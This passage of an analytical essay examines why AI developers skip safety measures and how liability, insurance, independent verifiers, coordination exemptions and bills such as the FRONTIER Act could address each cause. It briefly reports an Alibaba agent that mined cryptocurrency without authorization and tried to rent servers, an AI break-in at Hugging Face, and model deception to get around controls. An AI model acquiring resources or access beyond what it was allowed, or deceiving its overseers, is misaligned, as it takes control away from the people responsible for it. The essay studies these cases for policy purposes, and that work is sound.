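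Competition explains little of this. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to the same customers as Google and had stronger safeguards, and the other three companies disclosed Irregular's incidents before Google did. Product priorities are a more plausible cause. Gleave points out that wide safety margins are hardest to apply to hacking, because writing malicious code resembles ordinary programming and coding agents bring in the revenue. But Anthropic and OpenAI face the same problem, so the difference is probably how much influence safety staff have when a product is ready to ship.

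According to Google's *2026负责任AI进展报告* (2026), DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while a Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors makes recommendations. Naming the forum is clearer than referring to an "appropriate" body, as DeepMind's framework does. The forum would still be a weak check if the people who want to launch a product can outvote those who want to wait. Weak authority would explain the safeguards, the worse persuasion results and the missing safety report. It explains the late disclosure less well, since a security executive defended that decision. The table gives this explanation low confidence because it is based on outcomes rather than records of what happened in the forum.

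Google's political conduct doesn't show whether race pressure is its main reason for leaving safety measures unused, either. The Future of Life Institute wants Google DeepMind to align its policy positions with its leaders' stated commitments to safety. Opposition to laws that bind every developer would be further evidence against that explanation, but Google also signed the European Union's Code of Practice.

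Google took more care with Gemini 4 Argon. It first offered the model to a select group of people who defend computer systems (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on resistance to jailbreaks for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm. It also has a section on how to rate a jailbreak's severity, the issue Shah raised in objecting to FAR.AI's test. In Gray Swan's test of cheating, the Gemini 4 models improved on Gemini 3.8 Flash but trailed the leaders.

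This improvement fits both explanations. Google may have decided that a more powerful model needed more protection, or the embarrassment in July may have strengthened its safety staff. FAR.AI plans to add new models to its leaderboard, and a result for Gemini 4 would show whether the new tests led to better safeguards.

### xAI's version of the same pattern

According to Cognitive Revolution, Grok 4.5 was easier to break than Gemini but, like Gemini, was notably robust on biology. This counts against Elon Musk's dislike of censorship as the main cause. Someone who rejected filters on principle but made an exception for a plague would have little reason not to make one for nerve gas. It seems more likely that a small team covered only the most obvious danger. xAI's parent company could easily pay for a larger team, so its leaders chose to keep the team small, though their reason remains unclear.

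### What Chinese rules require

The Future of Life Institute describes China's AI regulation as a mixture of binding laws, local regulations, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance. The main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have applied to services offered to the public in mainland China since August 2023. A provider must keep its model from producing banned content, including calls to overthrow the state, pornography and incitement to ethnic hatred. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities.

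A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets numerical targets for these duties. A provider should keep at least 500 test questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. Chinese regulators also check for excessive caution, so the model should refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions that it ought to answer.

Since September 2025, providers in China have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. These labels are easier to remove than the watermark OpenAI built for ChatGPT. But because the rule covers every provider in the country, none has to fear losing domestic users to a rival that doesn't label its output.

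The Interim Measures don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public, so they don't cover the risks of internal use. The binding national rules also don't explicitly require developers to test whether a model can help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework lists such weapons and loss of control among the risks, but it is voluntary. None of these rules requires a developer to publish a safety framework.

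The Chinese developers' grades fairly closely track which kinds of safety Chinese law requires. In the summer index, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a C− for current harms, which the law addresses, compared with Meta's D−. Both got an F for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests that the law does not require. DeepSeek fits this pattern less well because it got a D− for current harms under the same laws.

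A Chinese developer gets almost nothing in return for testing its models for weapons risks, so even a small cost can outweigh the benefit. In the formula, L is large for banned political content because the developer could lose its permission to operate, but no comparable penalty applies to leaving a biological weapons risk untested. "Direct cost" is therefore an awkward name for the cause here, since the simplest of these tests are cheap.

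### Silence in China

Chinese developers' silence partly reflects different disclosure habits. They submit their security assessments to regulators rather than publishing them, so a company can do a good deal of testing that foreigners never see. In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model with a safety evaluation that the first version, posted in January, had lacked. The evaluation also found that a separate risk-control system in DeepSeek's own service made answers safer than those of the model alone. Benchmarks that test only the model would not measure that protection, and anyone who downloads the weights would not get it.

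The little direct evidence on weapons risks suggests that the practice itself is missing, since Z.ai told the institute it had not retrained its model to look for weapons-related abilities. But this covers only one kind of test at one company, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud do in private.

The companies made different things public in 2026. DeepSeek released its V4 model with open weights. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found the model's safeguards brittle. Z.ai described its emergency preparations in the survey, and Alibaba Cloud reported on its models' misaligned behavior. One Alibaba agent, ROME, mined cryptocurrency without authorization and tried to rent servers elsewhere. Gleave thinks this was arguably a scarier near-miss than OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because it looks like an attempt to acquire resources rather than to cheat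 on a test.

Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, isn't in the table because the institute didn't assess it. The three Chinese companies in the table differ too much from each other to support a guess about Moonshot.

The Future of Life Institute says that a strategy for very advanced AI that relies entirely on government guidance amounts to "complete passivity". It gives identical advice to DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, although Z.ai reports having an unpublished plan of its own. The criticism is fair where the state has set no rule, but a Chinese company may have less freedom than an American one to go beyond what the government wants. eWeek's *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* describes a "concerted effort" by the Chinese government to keep the country's models open, so a developer that withheld its weights for safety reasons might go against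 official policy.

### Is race pressure the common cause?

If one cause explains most of the industry's gap, it is probably race pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta compete with each other, and all four weakened their promises to pause. Competition can also produce the other causes. A company in a hurry hires engineers for its next model instead of testers, its managers cut a few more days from each round of testing, and its executives have a motive to believe the danger is remote.

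Rivalry can block even cooperation that requires almost nothing of developers. Gleave describes a workshop at which FAR.AI discussed whether developers should notify each other before training models that reason in a form people can't read. People worried about leaking intellectual property resisted the proposal, even though the notice would have revealed nothing about the method.

The best argument against this view is that pressure on every company can't by itself explain why they behave so differently. Anthropic and OpenAI are at the front of the race and had the strongest safeguards in FAR.AI's comparison. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reports a serious jailbreak, one developer treats it as a top priority and another replies, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap." He doesn't name them, but they sell in the same market. Several companies behind the leaders also lack measures they could adopt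 without giving rivals an advantage, such as a published safety framework.

Both arguments can be right, because the cause that separates careful companies from careless ones may not be the easiest one to remove. Suppose four developers differ only in how much they think the measure from the earlier example is worth. For each of them, it costs $8 million directly and loses $15 million to rivals.

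| Value of the measure to the developer | Adopts now? | Adopts if the race ends? | Adopts if its estimate of the risk doubles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $20 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| $10 million | No | Yes | No |
| $5 million | No | No | No |

The race is equally intense for all four developers, so it doesn't explain why their decisions differ. But ending it would change the decisions of two of the three that now decline, while doubling their estimates of the risk would change only one decision. Critics will therefore blame the companies' beliefs if they compare the companies, but the race if they ask what would change the decisions.

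If the measure cost only $1 million and gave rivals nothing, all four developers would already use it, however intense the race.

The mix of causes therefore differs by tier. The leaders already run most of the easy measures, so the ones they lack are mostly burdensome ones that rivals could exploit, such as long pauses. This is partly why race pressure looks like their main obstacle. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai lack much easier measures, including written tests of biological knowledge, and the race is a poor excuse for leaving those out. They also compete hard, and Gleave thinks China is largely trying not to be left behind. If they adopted the easy measures, race pressure might well become their main obstacle too.

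## Which remedy fits which cause

A remedy does little if it addresses the wrong cause. Ending the race, for example, wouldn't give a company the staff to run its safety tests, and lending it testers would do little if its leaders saw no danger to test for. Schneider and Ingram (1990) make a general version of this point in *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools*. They sort the tools of government into five kinds, each based on a different assumption about why people aren't acting. The paper isn't about AI, but its categories correspond fairly well to the reasons developers leave safety measures unused.

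| Tool | Assumed reason for not acting | Example for AI developers | Cause it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The law doesn't require the action, or doesn't allow it | A mandatory test, or permission for rivals to delay releases together | Race pressure |
| Incentives | Acting doesn't pay | Fines, lawsuits, grants | Direct cost, race pressure |
| Capacity-building | People lack information, skills or resources | Shared testers and free filters | Capacity gap, and disbelief due to ignorance |
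| Symbolic and hortatory | People disagree with the values behind the action | Presenting published test results as a form of openness | Ideological objection |
| Learning | Nobody understands the problem well enough | Independent trials of safeguards | Doubt about efficacy, and disbelief where evidence is thin |

A policy tool can fail because the assumption behind it is wrong. Incentives are based on the assumption that people know they have a choice and have enough information to make it. Schneider and Ingram mention surveys of why juvenile courts had not adopted programs in which young offenders compensate or meet their victims. Most of the courts hadn't thought about it, so telling them about the programs would have made more sense than fining them.

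Weak authority inside a company fits the scheme less well, because the scheme mostly treats whoever has to act as a single decision-maker. The closest match is authority tools, which governments use mainly to direct their own officials. A law can similarly specify who inside a company must approve a release.

### Evidence for people who doubt the danger

A developer that thinks catastrophe is too unlikely to act on needs evidence, such as reports of near-misses. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make developers report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The July version covers stolen model weights, loss of control, and models that deceive their developers to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It doesn't cover deception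 during a test designed to provoke it.

Such reports would go to the government and to state attorneys general who asked for them. A skeptical executive at another company would learn nothing from them unless somebody passed the information on. Felstead therefore lists direct sharing of incidents and near-misses as one way developers could cooperate.

Some dangers are too new to have a record of incidents. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track the extent to which AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides.

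Evidence of danger works best on people who haven't made up their minds. Yann LeCun already had, and he blamed the break-in at Hugging Face on badly designed sandboxes. Evidence also doesn't help when a developer already accepts the danger but leaves safety measures unused for another reason. It might even do harm in that case, since an incident that shows how dangerous a model is also shows competitors how capable it is.

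Executives who think a disaster is unlikely will also discount the threat of liability for it. A court can order a company to pay whether or not its executives believed in the risk, but they choose safety measures beforehand, using their own low estimate of the probability. The hypothetical developer that puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% values its safety measure at $4 million, against a total cost of $23 million. Liability alone would change its decision only if the loss it expected to bear in a disaster rose from $10 billion to more than $57.5 billion. Many companies could not pay that much, and liability beyond what a company owns does not make it more cautious.

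A fine for skipping a safety measure works better on developers who doubt the risk, because it doesn't depend on a disaster happening. Insurance also works better on them if the insurer takes the risk more seriously than they do.

### Liability, insurance and cheaper tools

Insurance can make developers less careful because somebody else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers do enough to outweigh it, for example by inspecting customers, refusing to cover reckless ones, setting premiums according to risk, or paying for safety research.

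Suppose every developer has to buy $10 billion of insurance, and the insurer puts the chance of a disaster that year at 0.5%. A measure that removes 40% of the risk saves the insurer $20 million in expected claims, so it can cut the premium by up to that much. With the full discount, even the skeptical developer would come out $12 million ahead after paying the $8 million direct cost. Competitors would get the same offer, so the developer should also lose less to them.

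In his paper, Cristian Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. Insurers have less to add when a product harms its buyers, because customers already punish the company for that. For frontier AI, Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, under rules that encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual (one owned by the companies it insures). The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns.

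These conditions respond to failures elsewhere, where insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and some have encouraged box-checking or helped customers hide information. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut. Its owners might still agree on lenient standards, though each would also be paying for the others' disasters. Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear without a law. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

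When developers skip a safety measure because of its direct cost, liability can make them take into account more of the harm to outsiders. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that Rep. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. But Scholz points out that if liability is high enough to make the most accident-prone firms safe, better-run firms will spend too much on precautions. Inspectors, by contrast, can concentrate on the firms that need them.

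Schneider and Ingram also distinguish a charge from a sanction. A charge is proportional to the burden an activity puts on society, and people who pay it may carry on. A sanction is deliberately disproportionate because it is meant to stop the activity. Damages work rather like a charge, which is reasonable when a chatbot gives bad tax advice. A charge is a poor response to the release of a model that might help someone start a pandemic, since no payment could undo the harm.

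Shared tools make safety measures cheaper. Developers could pool computing power for safety tests, which Felstead notes would especially help smaller companies, and build on free classifiers. This helps a company that wants a filter but finds it expensive. A company that sees no danger won't install even a free filter, and one that fears annoying its users will still worry that the filter will block harmless requests.

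### Trials for people who doubt the measures

A developer that doubts that a safeguard works needs to see it tested by someone with no stake in the result. In a good trial, the same attackers would try to misuse the same model with and without the safeguard, and the testers would publish the failures too. Developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot.

The FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization, which could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this approach because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law, so the requirements can change as methods improve. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington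 Examiner, argues that private verifiers are needed because the right tests don't exist yet.

That last argument is also a reason to be cautious, because a verifier without good tests can offer only an informed opinion. The July bill's standard is also vague. Under it, precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier chosen and paid by the developer may also hesitate to report bad news. The bill tries to guard against this by having Congress's auditors report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

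More trials are the wrong remedy when a company already believes a safeguard works but finds it inconvenient, because another year of research would give the company a respectable reason to delay using it.

### Rules and agreements that bind rivals

Race pressure calls for something that changes what competitors do. The law can permit developers to act together or require them all to act.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would permit coordination rather than require it. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), it would create a legal exemption that lets companies share information about AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit high-risk models if they gave written notice first and had no other purpose. The attorney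 general could ask a court to stop anyone who abused the exemption. Google and the Future of Life Institute support the bill. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode says companies that can coordinate without legal risk no longer have an excuse for staying silent.

The bill's exemption from competition law would remove an obstacle for developers that want to cooperate, but it would not motivate a company that sees a rival's delay as a chance to get ahead. If the exemption becomes law and nobody uses it, competition law was probably not what kept developers from cooperating.

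A requirement also binds developers who are unwilling to adopt a measure, and it can work without covering every competitor in the world. The hypothetical developer adopts its measure once the expected loss to rivals falls from $15 million to below $12 million. If American competitors account for two-thirds of the $15 million, a law binding only them would reduce the loss to $5 million, which is low enough for the developer to adopt the measure. Foreign competition could still deter a developer from pausing for several years. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which asked the US government to support an international effort.

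Developers must also be able to predict that their rivals will face the same rule. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House set up a voluntary review of new models before release. In August five Democratic senators complained that federal oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). If they are right, the review does little to reduce race pressure, because a developer that accepts a two-month delay can't be sure its rivals will have to do the same.

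### Objections of principle

A company that regards refusals as censorship may accept other precautions if the law separates them from refusals. The FRONTIER Act partly does this. Its July definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons that is "not otherwise publicly available" and excludes publicly accessible information, so a model's explanation of a published paper on a virus would not count. Some biologists would object that a model might help a novice by putting scattered public facts together. The exclusion makes the bill easier for defenders of free expression to accept, but probably somewhat less protective.

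Persuasion works better when it draws on values people already hold. Texas chose the slogan "Don't Mess With Texas" to appeal for clean roads after finding that men under 35 dropped much of the litter. An advocate of open weights might respond to the argument that publishing test results is part of being open, but is unlikely to respond to a lecture on the dangers of openness.

If a company cites free expression but is really worried about losing customers, narrowing the definition of harmful speech will only lead it to raise another objection. Where persuasion fails, governments and large companies can make safety tests a condition of buying a model. A developer can still refuse on principle, but it loses the contract. Such conditions put little pressure on a company that earns its money from individual users, and buyers can just as easily demand weaker safeguards.

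### Help for small teams and power for ignored ones

A developer short of specialists needs people and tools more than persuasion. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange information about risks and support a fund for independent safety research. But the members Felstead lists are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are among the companies that least need help. A similar service for fast followers might lend them biologists for a few weeks per model and train engineers to run the tests.

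Fining a company that is short of safety staff could make things worse by taking money it would have spent on hiring. Training makes safety staff better informed, but that doesn't help if the company ignores them.

The remedy for weak authority is to let staff take bad news past an executive who doesn't want to hear it. An independent safety officer would report to the board, and only the board could dismiss them. If that failed, whistleblower protection would let other employees go outside the company. If Devin Kim's account of xAI is accurate, either measure might have helped him, but a larger testing budget would not have.

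Outside auditors provide another route. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, even if the developer's executives disagreed. Scholz defends this sort of duplication because companies, insurers and public inspectors each overlook different things, so a dangerous mistake goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it.

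Formal power can still be hollow. A chief executive who considers the whole subject a distraction can appoint a safety officer who agrees.

### What has moved developers so far

Deadlines seem to have had some effect. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Meta published its first in February, the month of the Paris AI summit, which was the publication deadline for companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. xAI published one in August, when the European Union's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply.

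Timing alone can't establish that companies published their frameworks because of the deadlines. Anthropic published its framework in 2023, before any of the deadlines, and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but still had no published framework in 2026. Most likely, deadlines make hesitant companies publish sooner. They do less for quality, since xAI published a framework without specifying who decides what to do after a bad test result.

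The newer rules, which call for more than a document, are harder to judge. California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315, New York's related RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice are too recent for there to be good evidence of how much they change what developers do.

Lawsuits and publicity have sometimes worked faster, though on narrower problems. Meta deleted its rules allowing romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them, and OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raine family sued. In both cases the pressure came after the harm, and the public could easily picture the victims. A missing test for biological weapons would not attract similar publicity until people had been harmed.

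The federal government is now pressing for audits too. The White House's new AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which also compares the three main proposals before Congress. None of these proposals is law.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
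|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers |
| Control over release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Developers need approval before each release | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| Causes it addresses best | Race pressure, direct cost, weak authority | Race pressure | Doubt about efficacy, weak authority |

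The last row is an inference from the bills' contents. The SAFE AI Act covers the most causes. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which seems to cover an AI agent that breaks into another company. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities, so a careful company would not have to slow down alone. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and describes the proposal as a floor that states may exceed. Most of the proposal's provisions would take 18 months to come into force, and by then developers will have released several more generations of models.

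None of the three would override stronger state laws, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

Developers also try to shape the rules that would bind them. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop. This is some evidence against the view that race pressure is Anthropic's main obstacle, since a company held back by rivals should want a strong law for everyone. But Anthropic may have thought that only a weaker bill could pass.

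### Would a binding law make diagnosis unnecessary?

One view is that nobody needs to know why companies skip precautions, because if the law requires a safety test and the government enforces it, a developer has to run the test whether its problem is disbelief, cost or competition. A coalition of advocacy groups took a similar position in a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards.

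The numbers partly support the coalition. When a measure is clearly defined and a company is able to carry it out, a law with real penalties makes it much less important why the developer left the measure unused. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a large developer could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, so skipping a measure for a year could cost $365 million. Even if the developer saw only a 10% chance of having to pay, the expected fine would be $36.5 million. That exceeds the hypothetical measure's total cost of $23 million, so even a developer that thought the measure worthless would adopt it.

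Many safety measures are hard to define clearly. A law can require a test for help with biological weapons, but the result depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities. A developer that takes the danger seriously will keep testing after the first reassuring result, but one that thinks the exercise is pointless can comply by running the weakest test that qualifies and learn little about its model. Scholz similarly argues that rules in general are only a means to an end and can't specify everything a firm ought to do.

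Some developers are also beyond the law's practical reach. The July bill would require a framework only from companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It would require roughly five companies to hire a verifier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A fast follower that reproduces leading capabilities cheaply could fall below both the revenue and spending thresholds. Congress could fine a Chinese developer that does business in the United States, but it couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded. Cheaper tools, shared evidence and international agreements are more promising for such companies, and choosing among them requires some idea of why the companies leave safety measures unused.

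Some firms cannot comply even if the law requires them to. A law can't create virologists, and if every frontier developer has to hire an auditor by the same date, some may have to take whoever is available. RAND considers the highest standard of weight security impossible for now, so a law that demanded it immediately would effectively ban the models it covered, or regulators would quietly decline to enforce it.

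Regulators can act before they know why a developer isn't using a safety measure. Scholz describes agencies that begin cooperatively, overlook minor violations by firms with good records, punish deliberate violators heavily, and resume cooperation once a firm reforms. One study found that American workplace-safety authorities using this approach reduced injuries more efficiently than those relying on deterrence. A company's response is also evidence about the cause. If an AI regulator lends a developer two biologists and a set of tests, a company that lacked staff will probably use them. If the tests are still unused six months later, the regulator has a good reason to move on to fines.
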